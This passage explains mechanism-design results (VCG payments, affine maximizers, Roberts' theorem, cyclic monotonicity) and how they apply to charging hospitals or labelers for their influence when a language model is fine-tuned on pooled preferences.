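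Keeping the prices secret creates a different problem, because the operator may cheat. VCG payments remove only the participants' reason to lie. The operator could charge Ana 5 dollars instead of 4 by claiming that C was worth 14 dollars to Ben and Chloe. Vickrey faced the same problem with auctions. He concluded that the seller would have to show the winner the second-highest bid, and suggested having a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids to keep out fake ones.

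It also does not give people equal influence. If Ana were richer and would pay three times as much for each option, A would total 30 dollars, B 27 and C 13. A would win, and Ana would still be 17 dollars ahead after paying 13 dollars, although nobody's taste in answers had changed. *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* criticizes Clarke's mechanism for giving wealthier voters disproportionate influence, and proposes correcting this by weighting votes according to wealth.

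Finally, Ana may not realize that honesty is her best strategy. She might treat the form like an ordinary negotiation and report only 3 dollars for B, hoping for a lower bill. The total for B would fall to 12, C would win with 13, and she would end up with nothing instead of 2 dollars. Vickrey thought his auction had a great advantage because bidders need to think only about what the item is worth to them and don't have to study their rivals. But they get that benefit only if they understand the rule well enough to trust it.

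Even people who understand the payment rule may not take much care over their answers. In a group of a thousand, one person's report will rarely change the choice, and people whose reports don't change it pay nothing, so a careless answer usually gets the same result as a careful one. Clarke admitted that under his scheme, as under any other method of collective choice, individuals would have little reason to work out their own preferences carefully. He expected most of them to leave the estimate to the government, and people with unusual tastes to form groups that would report on their behalf. The hospitals already resemble such groups. A hospital's report is more likely to change the trained model than a single doctor's would be, so the hospital has more reason to find out what the model is worth before reporting.

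## Which aggregation rules payments can support

The VCG mechanism counts every dollar of reported value equally, but an operator may not want that. The operator might want to give Ana more say because she uses the assistant most, or make option C harder to choose because long answers might sometimes reveal confidential material. Payments can keep people honest under both of these rules, but not under a rule that always helps whichever user is worst off.

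### Weights and penalties

An *affine maximizer* gives each participant $i$ a weight $w_i$ and each option $x$ a fixed bonus or penalty $c_x$. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$c_x+\sum_i w_i\,\hat v_i(x).$$

The VCG choice rule is the case where every weight is 1 and every $c_x$ is 0. The operator has to set these numbers before seeing the reports, and may also leave some options off the list. If every weight is positive, the following payment makes the rule truthful, where $a$ is the winning option:

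$$p_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\left[\max_x\Big(c_x+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\hat v_j(x)\Big)-\Big(c_a+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\hat v_j(a)\Big)\right].$$

The proof adds one step to the VCG proof. Multiplying participant $i$'s utility by $w_i$ gives the weighted total that the operator maximizes, minus a term that $i$ can't change.

The table shows what happens as Ana's weight grows while Ben and Chloe keep a weight of 1.

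| Ana's weight | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner | Ana pays | Ben pays | Chloe pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 13 | B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 13 | B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 13 | A | 4.33 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 2, B still wins, but Ana pays half as much. Ben and Chloe now have to pay, because A would win if either of them did not report. With a weight of 3, A wins, Ana pays $4.33, and the true value to the group drops from $15 to $10.

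Weights can also offset the influence of wealth. If Ana were richer and would pay three times as much for every option, a weight of one-third would bring the totals back to 10, 15 and 13, and she would pay 12 dollars for B. But the operator would need to learn about her wealth from something other than her own report, because she would have a reason to lie if the weight depended on what she said she could afford.

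Suppose everyone's weight is 1 and the operator puts a penalty of 6 dollars on C. The totals become 10, 15 and 7. B still wins, and Ana pays nothing, since B would win without her too. The price Ben would have to pay for C to win rises from 5 dollars to 11. If C were worth 20 dollars to him, it would win with a total of 19, and he would pay 11 dollars. So people can get past a safety limit set by a penalty if they pay enough. That may be right for a risk that a large enough benefit would justify, but the operator should take any option with a worse risk off the list.

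Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, interpret the fixed term as representing values that individual preferences leave out, such as the welfare of future generations. It could also represent the preference of the client who wants long answers but isn't asked. A 3-dollar bonus for C would be enough to make it win. In fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues' penalty for deviating from the original model is also a fixed term.

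### Roberts' theorem

In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved that, under broad conditions, payments can't support anything else. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the conditions as follows, for participants with quasi-linear utility:

- There is a finite number of options, and at least three.
- Each participant may attach any real number to each option.
- The rule is deterministic.
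- Every option wins under some set of reports.

If some system of payments makes such a rule truthful, the rule is an affine maximizer with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

The theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for groups that can use money. Dictatorship is still possible, as the affine maximizer that gives one person all the weight. Payments also allow every other way of weighting people, which is a large gain, but they don't allow any other kind of rule. Ma and colleagues extend the result to some types of utility that aren't quasi-linear.

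Roberts also asserted the converse, that every affine maximizer can be made truthful. Carbajal and colleagues point out an exception when some weights are zero. Suppose the operator gives Ana all the weight and breaks ties in her ranking by choosing the option Ben likes least. This is an affine maximizer, but Ben will misreport which option he likes least, and no payment can stop him. The converse holds if the tie-breaking rule is also required to be truthful.

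### From prices to weights

The proof begins with the prices that the others' reports fix for one person. Suppose Ana gets option $a$ when her valuation is $v$ and option $b$ when it is $v'$. Honesty has to be best in both cases, so

$$v(a)-p_a\ge v(b)-p_b \quad\text{and}\quad v'(b)-p_b\ge v'(a)-p_a.$$

Together these give

$$v(b)-v(a)\;\le\; p_b-p_a\;\le\; v'(b)-v'(a).$$

When a changed report moves the choice from $a$ to $b$, the difference in price between them must lie between the reporter's value for $b$ relative to $a$ before the change and that relative value after it. This is possible only if the rule satisfies *weak monotonicity*, which means that the relative value does not fall when the choice moves from $a$ to $b$. The VCG choice rule satisfies this condition. When Ben raises his report for C from 8 to 100, C's lead over B in his report grows from 3 to 95, and the price difference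 of 5 dollars lies in between.

The same inequality leaves the operator little freedom over prices. If valuations can vary continuously, two almost identical reports can lead to different options. As the reports get closer, the range of possible price differences between those options narrows to a single value. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* shows that VCG payments, in their general Groves form, are then the only payments that support choosing the option with the highest total value.

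Weak monotonicity implies a property of the whole group's reports called positive association of differences. If $a$ wins and everyone then changes their report so that $a$ gains relative to every other option, $a$ still wins. This is because the changes can be made one person at a time, and weak monotonicity prevents the choice from moving away from $a$ at any step.

Roberts's own derivation of the weights from there is hard to follow, and Dobzinski and Nisan call it "somewhat magical" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. Mishra and Sen give a more intuitive proof. They start with neutral rules, whose results depend only on the numbers and not on the options' names. Each option can then be treated as a list of values, one for each person. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, B is (6, 5, 4) and C is (0, 8, 5). Mishra and Sen show that a truthful neutral rule must rank such lists consistently,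 that whether B ranks above C can't depend on the numbers for A, and that adding the same amounts to both lists leaves their order unchanged.

The weights come mainly from this last property. Moving from C to B changes the three people's values by (+6, −3, −1). If the rule counts that change as an improvement from one starting point, it must do so from every starting point, however much each person already has. Two improvements in a row are also an improvement, and so is half of one. The changes that count as improvements therefore fill one side of a flat plane through zero, and the plane's tilt gives the weights. This means the rule trades Ana's dollars for Ben's at a fixed rate. If the rule isn't neutral, the comparison can also depend on which options are involved, which produces the fixed terms $c_x$.

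The argument links improvements into chains, so it needs a third option. Majority voting works between two options but can produce a cycle with three. Suppose Ana ranks the options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Helping the worst-off

Maximin, a rule for helping the worst-off, has no fixed exchange rate. It finds the lowest value that anyone gets from each option and picks the option where this value is highest. For the three colleagues' true valuations it picks B, because B is worth at least 4 dollars to everyone and each of the other options is worth nothing to somebody. The difficulty is getting the true valuations.

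Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose between a formal and a casual style. Ben values formal at 3 dollars and casual at 5.

| Ana's valuation (formal, casual) | Lowest value under formal | Lowest value under casual | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | formal |
| (10, 8) | 3 | 5 | casual |

Ben's report is the same in both rows, so Ana faces the same prices. In the first row she prefers formal by 1 dollar, and she will accept it only if it costs at most 1 dollar more than casual. In the second row she prefers formal by 2 dollars but gets casual. Formal has to cost at least 2 dollars more than casual to stop her from reporting (2, 1). No price difference meets both conditions. The rule fails weak monotonicity because the choice moved to casual even though Ana's value for casual relative to formal fell from −1 to −2.

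Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, fails on the same numbers. The products for formal and casual are 6 and 5 in the first row and 30 and 40 in the second, so the rule again chooses formal in the first row and casual in the second, which leads to the same contradiction.

Letting the model mix the two styles doesn't help. Maximin would still choose formal every time in the first row and casual every time in the second. Nash welfare would choose formal three times in four in the first row and never in the second. The mixture would then have to cost Ana at most 0.75 dollars more than casual and also at least 1.50 dollars more, which is impossible.

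These results matter for alignment because both rules have supporters in that field. Sun and colleagues note that their payment formula doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF or Nash welfare, because neither objective is a sum with one term for each group. The example of the two styles shows that no other formula will work either if people can hold any valuations.

A developer can still have good moral reasons for choosing maximin, but then needs either to have information that people can't profitably distort or to tolerate some lying. One compromise is to fix the weights in advance, for example by giving double weight to a hospital with poorer patients. Fixed weights help groups the developer already knows to be badly off, but they can't respond to need that shows up only in the reports, and maximin is attractive because it can.

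### Limits on what people can report

Roberts assumed that people may attach any number to any option. AI developers often don't allow this. On Sun and colleagues' common scale, no reward can be negative, and each group's rewards must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. The theorem doesn't cover such reports. (Setting everyone's least favourite option to zero, as in the table for Ana, Ben and Chloe, is harmless, because the differences between options can still be anything.)

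However, payments can't make people report honestly under maximin, even when everyone's preferences are on a common scale. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 points to divide among three replies, and a point is worth a dollar to its owner.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 36 | 55 | 9 |
| Ana, first valuation | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Ana, second valuation | 52 | 40 | 8 |

Maximin picks reply 1 with Ana's first valuation and reply 2 with her second, even though her value for reply 2 relative to reply 1 has fallen from −10 to −12. Nash welfare makes the same two choices, so it fails as well.

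When the values people can report are limited, payments can support some rules that aren't affine maximizers. In an example from Mishra and Sen, two people assign values between 0 and 1 to options $a$, $b$ and $c$. The rule adds up the values, subtracts 1.5 from the total for $a$, and picks the option with the highest result. But if the first person prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5, $c$ wins, however strongly the second person prefers $b$. This exception means the rule isn't an affine maximizer. Payments can still make it truthful because the penalty prevents $a$ from winning when the exception applies, which leaves only a choice between $b$ and $c$.

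That rule depends on treating the options differently, and it is hard to see why an operator would want it. Mishra and Sen prove that if the rule is neutral, meaning it treats all options alike, and each person can give each option any value within a fixed open interval, the weighted sum is again the only possibility. Their proof doesn't cover points that must add up to 100, because raising one value then forces another down. But it covers the simplest rating form, where people score every option separately between a minimum and a maximum.

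### Two options, or one number each

The operator has much more freedom in choosing a rule when there are only two options. Carbajal and colleagues show that suitable payments then make a rule truthful if the other people's reports set a cut-off for each person. One option wins when that person's preference for it is above the cut-off, and the other wins when that preference is below the cut-off.

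This allows rules that dampen strong preferences. Suppose Ana would gain 100 dollars from one reply, and nine other people would each gain 4 dollars from the alternative. Ana wins by 100 to 36 if the operator adds up dollars, but loses by 10 to 18 if the operator adds up the square roots of those amounts. Under the square-root rule, she would get her reply only if it were worth more than 324 dollars to her, and she would have to pay 324 dollars for it. Maximin fails even with two options because it depends on more than the difference between Ana's two values. It gives her formal only in the first row of the table, but she preferred formal more strongly in the second, so no cut-off could produce that result.

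More rules also become available when a single number describes everything a person wants. Suppose the company can add a citation tool, which only Ana needs, or a coding tool, which only Ben and Chloe need, or neither. The operator knows who needs which tool, but not how much it is worth to them. If the citation tool is worth 6 dollars to Ana and the coding tool is worth 4 dollars each to Ben and Chloe, the coding tool has the higher total value, 8 dollars to 6. But the operator could instead compare the sums of the squared values, which favours people with intense needs, and the citation tool would win by 36 to 32. Ana would pay the lowest value she could report and still win, which is the square root of 32, or about 5.66 dollars.

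*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains that when each person has only one number to report, payments can support any rule under which a higher report never turns a winner into a loser. This includes even maximin, which Ana broke in the example of the two styles by changing two numbers at once. She can't do that if she has only one to report.

Other patterns in people's valuations can also make rules beyond the affine maximizers truthful. The median, for example, isn't an affine maximizer, yet it is truthful without payments when preferences are single-peaked. But the pattern has to be strong. Carbajal and colleagues extend Roberts' theorem to infinitely many options, such as every position on a slider, when people may hold any continuous valuation. Knowing only that similar lengths are worth similar amounts therefore doesn't give the operator any more rules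 to choose from.

### Checking loops of reports

Weak monotonicity compares only two reports at a time, which isn't always enough to ensure that payments can support a rule. In *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) give an example in which a person must be one of three types.

| | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Value of option 3 | The rule picks |
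|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | option 1 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | option 2 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | option 3 |

Every pair of types passes the test, but no set of prices makes every type report honestly. If option 1 is free, option 2 must cost at least 55, or type 1 will pretend to be type 2. Option 3 must cost at least 25 more than option 2, or type 2 will pretend to be type 3. Option 3 therefore costs at least 80, which is more than it is worth to type 3, so type 3 will pretend to be type 1.

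*Cyclic monotonicity* catches this. Take any list of valuations $v^1,\dots,v^m$ that one person might have, and arrange them in a loop, so that $v^{m+1}=v^1$. With the others' reports held fixed, the rule must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[v^k\big(f(v^k)\big)-v^k\big(f(v^{k+1})\big)\Big]\ge 0.$$

Each term is the value a type gains by reporting honestly instead of copying the next type in the loop. In a truthful mechanism, this gain is at least the charge for the honest report minus the charge for the copied one. These differences cancel around a full loop, so the terms must add up to at least zero. In the example they are −55, −25 and 75, which add up to −5, so no charges can make the rule truthful. If type 3 valued option 3 at 80 instead of 75, the sum would be zero, and charges of 0, 55 and 80 would work.

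Weak monotonicity is the special case of a loop with two reports. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that payments can make a rule truthful if and only if the rule satisfies the condition for every loop. Unlike Roberts' theorem, Rochet's result holds whatever valuations people can have. But it only lets the operator test a given rule, without listing the rules that pass, and there may be infinitely many loops to check.

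The shorter test, weak monotonicity, guarantees that suitable payments exist if the rule picks one option from a finite list and the average of any two possible valuations is also possible. Both conditions hold when people divide 100 points among three replies and the rule picks one reply. Fine-tuning usually fails the first condition because the developer chooses from infinitely many possible models. Sun and colleagues' version also fails the second, because each group reports its size, and the average of 3 and 4 people is not a possible size. Sun and colleagues describe checking cyclic monotonicity as complex and leave the search for a simpler condition to later work.

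### Random replies

Roberts' theorem also assumes a deterministic rule, whereas a language model usually draws its reply at random. A random rule can be truthful in two senses. The stricter sense requires honesty to be best even for someone who knows how the draw will turn out. For example, the operator could toss a coin to decide whether Ana gets a weight of 1 or 3, and charge everyone according to the result. B would win half the time and A the other half. Honesty is best whichever way the coin lands, even though the random mix of the two rules isn't an affine maximizer.

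The weaker version requires only that honesty is best on average, which is enough for people who don't mind risk. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the condition that replaces weak monotonicity in this case. With the others' reports held fixed, an honest person with valuation $v$ has average utility $U(v)$. Each possible report leads to a set of probabilities over the options and a charge, so the person's average utility from that report is a straight-line function of $v$. Because honesty is best on average, $U$ is the maximum of these functions, which makes it convex. The slope of $U$ with respect to the value of an option is the probability of that option. Conversely, any convex function whose slopes are probabilities gives a truthful rule, with a charge equal to the average value of the outcome minus $U(v)$.

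One such rule picks each option with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its total reported value. With totals of 10, 15 and 13, the rule picks B about 88 per cent of the time, C 12 per cent and A less than 1 per cent. For this rule, $U$ is the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials, plus an amount that the person can't affect. The rule sometimes picks an option with a lower total. An affine maximizer over the three settings would do that only if its weights or fixed terms were changed.

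The exponential rule can also be seen as choosing among trained models, each with its own probabilities of giving each reply, rather than among the replies themselves. Seen this way, its choice is deterministic, and it is an affine maximizer with a fixed bonus for models that spread their probabilities more evenly. Roberts' theorem still doesn't apply, because a hospital can't assign values to the models arbitrarily. If one model's probabilities are the average of two others', its value must be the average of their values. Sun and colleagues choose an affine maximizer for their training rule, but Roberts' theorem doesn't require one.

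### Which assumptions fit AI behaviour

Whether the restriction to affine maximizers matters in practice depends on what the group is choosing. When people disagree about how an assistant should handle a contested political question, their preferences may follow no pattern. Some want it to argue one side, some want it to stay neutral and some want it to decline, and any of them may care a lot or hardly at all. Limits on what people can pay don't by themselves lift the restriction if the operator wants to treat the options alike, so it makes sense to plan on using a weighted sum of people's reported values here.

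Answer length is different, since most people probably have an ideal length, and so is a tool that people either need or don't. But an operator who relies on such a pattern assumes that everyone's preferences fit it. If one user likes very short and very long answers but dislikes everything in between, using the median no longer gives that user a reason to be honest.

The most useful case may be a model that answers many prompts, with two candidate replies to each. Carbajal and colleagues' result for two options applies to each prompt separately if a person's benefits add up across prompts, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. The operator could then add up square roots on each prompt, or require a large majority before the model gives a risky reply. But the assumption fails for people who want the model to be consistent. Someone who values a blunt answer to one prompt only if the model is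 equally blunt on the next may gain by misreporting on the first to get the combination they want.

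## Charging groups for their influence on a fine-tuned model

Hospitals that share a fine-tuned model already expect to pay for it, so a provider can charge them for their influence on it. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sun and colleagues worked out what each hospital would owe under a version of the VCG mechanism. Each hospital's payment depends on which model the provider would have trained without that hospital.

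### What the groups report

Each group reports a reward model and the number of members it represents. The provider can't observe either, though it knows an upper limit on group size. In the examples below, every group's favourite reply has a reward of 1 and no reply has a reward below zero.

Let $r_i(x)$ be group $i$'s reward for reply $x$, let $m_i$ be its size, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a model gives reply $x$. For each prompt, the provider looks for the model that maximizes

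$$\sum_i m_i\sum_x \pi(x)\,r_i(x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The first part is the total value to the groups. The second is a penalty for departing from the original model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Sun and colleagues allow several kinds of penalty. This one uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training leaves the model unchanged and grows as the probabilities move. The best model is then

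$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i m_i r_i(x)}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, each extra unit of total reward makes a reply about 2.7 times as likely relative to other replies. A group can therefore shift the model by changing its rewards or by claiming more members.

### How groups gain when nobody pays

A group that sees some value in every reply always benefits from understating the reward for the reply it likes least. A group that already gives that reply a reward of zero can't go lower, but Sun and colleagues prove that it can usually gain by misreporting a reply it finds middling. Under the KL penalty, it should overstate the reward for a middling reply if it values that reply more than the average reply from a model trained on honest reports, and understate it if it values that reply less. This is because raising the reward for one reply draws probability from the others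 in proportion to how likely they are, which in effect swaps an average reply for that one.

Suppose a group values three replies at 1, 0.3 and 0, while a second group of the same size wants only the third. If the original model gives all three equally often and $\lambda$ is 1, honest reports lead to a model that gives them 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the time. That model is worth 0.46 to each member of the first group. The first group values the second reply at less than 0.46, so it reports 0 for that reply, which raises the model's value to each member to 0.47.

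The gain is small, and the group has to know something about the other reports to tell which way to lie. Honesty would be best if the middling reply were worth exactly the average, but Sun and colleagues argue that this is rare. Their theorem needs extra conditions when each group's rewards must add up to 1, because raising one reward then means lowering another. A group that values every reply at either 1 or 0 has no room to exaggerate those values, but it can still lie about its size.

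### The payment

Write $V_{-i}(\pi)$ for the value of model $\pi$ to all the groups except $i$, according to their reports, minus the penalty for departing from the original model. If $\pi^*$ is the model that the provider trains, group $i$ pays

$$p_i=\max_{\pi}V_{-i}(\pi)-V_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

This is the payment for an affine maximizer, with the penalty as the fixed term.

Suppose two groups with one member each share a model that can give only two replies and originally gives each half the time, and $\lambda$ is 1. Group 1 has rewards of (1, 0) and group 2 has rewards of (0, 1). If both report their preferences honestly, the preferences cancel out, the model stays unchanged, and each group gets a value of 0.50.

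Without group 1, the provider would train a model that gave reply 2 about 73 per cent of the time. This would be worth 0.73 to group 2, or 0.62 after subtracting the penalty of 0.11. When group 1 takes part, group 2 gets 0.50 and there is no penalty. Group 1 therefore pays the difference, 0.12, and nets 0.38.

Now suppose group 1 claims to have two members. The model gives reply 1 about 73 per cent of the time, so group 1's value rises to 0.73. Group 2 gets 0.27, and subtracting the penalty leaves 0.16. Group 1's payment rises to 0.46, which leaves it with 0.27. The table shows the results for other claims.

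| Size that group 1 claims | Value to group 1 | Penalty | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (it stays silent) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 (the truth) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | −0.31 |

The proof of truthfulness is the same as for the ordinary VCG mechanism. Group 1's net value is the two groups' true total value minus the penalty, minus a constant of 0.62. The total minus the penalty is 1 if group 1 tells the truth and 0.89 if it claims two members. Because a group's size is part of its valuation, the proof covers lies about size, rewards, or both.

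The payment has to include the penalty. If it didn't, group 1 would net 0.27 whatever it claimed, because the two groups' values in this example always add up to 1. If both groups liked the same reply and the payment still left out the penalty, group 1 would do better the more it exaggerated.

Including the penalty has some odd effects, however. Groups pay even when they agree. If both wanted reply 1, the trained model would give it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if the provider had trained it for only one group. The extra 15 percentage points are worth 0.15 to the other group but add 0.22 to the penalty, so each group pays 0.07. When the two groups disagree, each pays 0.12 for a model identical to the original. Both would have been better off without the training if they could have used the original for free.

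### Why the provider can't set a different price

Sun and colleagues describe the groups as sharing the cost of training, but the formula doesn't include that cost. They show that the provider has very little room to change the payments to match its expenses while keeping everyone honest.

This is hard to prove because group sizes are whole numbers. For example, when a group with rewards of (1, 0) reports two members instead of one, the value for each member rises by 0.23. The extra charge for reporting two must be at least 0.23 to stop a group of one from claiming two, and at most 0.46 to stop a group of two from claiming one. If only these two reports mattered, the provider could choose any extra charge in that range.

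But if a group reports that it likes all replies equally, its reported size has no effect on the trained model. A group of one can therefore move its reported rewards gradually from (1, 0) to (1, 1), switch its reported size to two without affecting anything, and then move its rewards gradually back to (1, 0). The need for honesty determines the change in price almost exactly at each small step. Adding up these changes gives an extra charge of 0.34, the difference between the payments of 0.46 and 0.12 in the table.

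With the KL penalty, small changes in the reports lead to small changes in the trained model. When this holds, any two payment rules that make honest reporting a group's best strategy can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. This property is called payment equivalence.

Adding a fixed fee of that kind to cover the provider's costs could leave some groups with a loss. Suppose one group wants only a reply that the original model almost never gives, and all the other groups want something else. The trained model will almost never give that reply either, so the group gets almost no value, and any fixed fee will leave it with a loss. If the provider instead offered a fixed discount, it would have to pay any group that likes all replies equally, since such a group owes nothing before the discount. Sun and colleagues conclude that if a payment rule makes honest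 reporting each group's best choice and never pays a group, it must charge at least as much as theirs. If the rule must also never leave an honest group with a loss, it can't exceed their charge by the same fixed amount in every case.

### What a reported size measures

The formula includes group size so that a hospital with many doctors counts for more than one with few. But the payment makes groups honest about how much they are willing to pay, which needn't reflect how many members they have.

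A hospital might have ten doctors who would each pay twice as much as doctors elsewhere for the replies they want. On the common scale, a favourite reply is worth 1 to everybody, so the hospital can't express its stronger preference through its rewards. Its valuation in money equals that of an ordinary hospital with twenty doctors, so its best strategy is to report twenty. By the same reasoning, a poor hospital does best by reporting fewer doctors than it has.

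A provider that wants true headcounts can check them against staff lists and use payments only to get groups to report their reward models honestly. But the wealthy hospital would then have a reason to exaggerate its rewards instead, because the formula would undercharge it for its influence. The proof also takes the list of groups as given, so it doesn't cover a hospital that signs up under several names.

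### Errors in the reward models

The provider may end up training on rewards that differ slightly from the ones a group reported. Sun and colleagues show that if the difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every reply, a group can gain at most

$$2m_i\varepsilon$$

by misreporting its rewards. The factor of 2 arises because an error can make the best model look worse by $m_i\varepsilon$ and another model look better by the same amount. For a hospital with 50 doctors and an error of 0.02, the limit is 2 units in total, or 0.04 per doctor.

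They argue that groups will tend to be honest when finding a good lie would cost more than this limit. This is less reassuring for large groups, because the limit grows with the number of members while the cost of working out a lie probably doesn't. The biggest hospitals therefore have the most reason to try. The theorem also doesn't cover groups that lie about their size. Finally, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any reply, however unlikely, so it may be large even for a reward model that is accurate on ordinary replies, if the model is far off on strange ones.

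### Tests on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, an open language model from Meta. In one test, a group that wanted a harmless assistant shared the model with a group that wanted a humorous one. In another, the model summarized Reddit posts for one group that cared about faithfulness to the post and another that cared about the summary's general quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

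To save on training, they trained one model on each reward model and then blended the two models' weights in various proportions. The provider chose from this finite list of blends. A group could lie in two ways: by multiplying its reported size by some factor, or by pushing its reported rewards away from the other group's, for example by reporting twice its own rewards minus the other group's. The second lie requires knowing what the other group wants.

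Both lies raised the value of the chosen model to the group that told them, but they also raised that group's payment. In every case, the group's value minus its payment was highest when it reported honestly.

Another simulation had three groups of sizes 4, 5 and 3, which wanted a helpful, a harmless and a humorous model respectively. It used scores from an earlier study of language models. The table shows the results when the first group misreported its size.

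| Size that group 1 claims | Value to group 1 | Payment | Net | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (the truth) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Claiming 6 members changed nothing, because the same model on the list still won. Claiming 8 members more than tripled the group's value and cut the total for all three groups by a third. These figures are the informative part of the experiment, since they show how much a group can gain by lying, and how much harm it can do, when nobody pays. With payments, the theorem already guarantees that no group can gain by lying, provided that the provider picks the best model from a fixed list and calculates the payments from the same list. When the group claimed 8 members, its net value after the payment fell by 2.26,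 exactly as much as the total did.

The tests leave out several difficulties that a real provider would face. They involved no human participants or actual payments, and the main tests had only two groups and two kinds of lie. The lists were also fixed before anyone lied. If the provider built its blends from the reward models the groups reported, a lie could change the list, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

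In a separate simulation of 100,000 random cases, five groups shared a model with ten possible replies. One group lied by moving some reward from its least favourite reply to its favourite. Moving 0.001 would have gained it about 0.001 without payments, but lost it about 0.00001 with them. Moving 0.1 would have gained it 0.018 without payments, but lost it 0.006 with them. The payment discourages small lies only weakly because a slight shift away from the best model barely reduces the total, and so barely reduces the liar's reward after payment. A hospital that rounds its rewards or estimates them carelessly will therefore lose very little.

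### The cost of training without each group

To calculate a group's payment, the provider needs to know what model it would have trained without that group. A provider with ten hospitals would have to train eleven models but would use only one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

One option is to use the intermediate models that developers normally save during training. The provider searches these for the one that would have been best for the other groups. This requires no extra training, and the payment is never negative. But the saved models depend on what the group reported, so the group may no longer do best by reporting honestly. Sun and colleagues think this dependence is complicated enough to make manipulation difficult in practice.

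Exploiting the shortcut isn't always difficult. In the model with two replies, suppose group 1 has one member and group 2 has two. Group 1 only has to claim to be the same size as group 2. If it honestly reports one member, training steadily lowers the model's chance of giving reply 1 from 50 to 27 per cent. Group 2 likes the final model best of all the saved ones, so group 1 pays nothing and nets 0.27. If group 1 claims two members, training doesn't change the model. The only model to compare it with is the original, so group 1 again pays nothing, but now nets 0.50. With the full payment, group 1 would have netted 0.19 by being honest and 0.07 by lying.

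The other shortcut is to train a separate model for each group, leaving out that group's reports, but to stop the training early. Each unfinished model depends only on the other groups' reports, so honesty remains the best strategy. However, the final model may suit those other groups better than the unfinished one does, in which case the payment is negative and the provider pays the group that was left out. If both groups have one member and like the same reply, and the provider stops the extra runs before they have changed anything, it has to pay each group 0.05. The provider also still has to start an extra run for every group.

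Even with the second shortcut, the main training run will stop short of the best possible model, which weakens the guarantee as it would for any VCG mechanism. Sun and colleagues leave open whether a provider can calculate payments with little computation while keeping all the guarantees.

Another way to save money is to reuse results from the main search. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers restaurants that pay for influence over a chatbot's recommendations in a food court. The platform tries many combinations of how strongly to promote each restaurant. It then uses the results as a starting point for estimating how well the other restaurants would have done if one were left out. The mechanism is only approximately truthful, and how much a restaurant could gain by lying depends on the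 errors in the search and in those estimates.

### Charging before training

The provider can avoid the extra runs by combining people's opinions before it trains the model and charging each person for their effect on the combined result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. Labelers assign a probability to each candidate answer instead of picking one, and the provider pools these probabilities into a single set for training.

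One pooling rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose one labeler's honest probabilities for two answers are 60 and 40 per cent, and everyone else reports 20 and 80. The lowest figures are 20 and 40, which rescale to about 33 and 67 per cent. If the first labeler instead reports about 87 and 13 per cent, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, which rescale to the 60 and 40 per cent that the labeler wanted, however many people disagree.

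Park and colleagues assume that labelers want the pooled opinion to be as close as possible to their own. The provider chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from everybody's opinions. Each labeler pays for the extra distance that their presence adds between the pooled opinion and the other labelers' opinions. Calculating this payment requires a short optimization over a few probabilities, which takes far less compute than training another model.

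The weak point in the proof of honesty is the measure of distance. Each pooling rule in Park and colleagues' family minimizes total distance, but each needs its own measure, so the proof holds only if labelers' dissatisfaction follows the formula that matches the provider's chosen rule. The proof also assumes that a labeler who assigns an answer a probability of 60 per cent would be unhappy if the pool assigned it 90. By contrast, Sun and colleagues assume that a group whose rewards for two replies are 0.6 and 0.4 would want the model to give the first every time.

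Collecting the money is also harder, because labelers normally expect to be paid for their work. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could tax them, or that an AI company could charge them individually. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* explores using influence as the reward instead.

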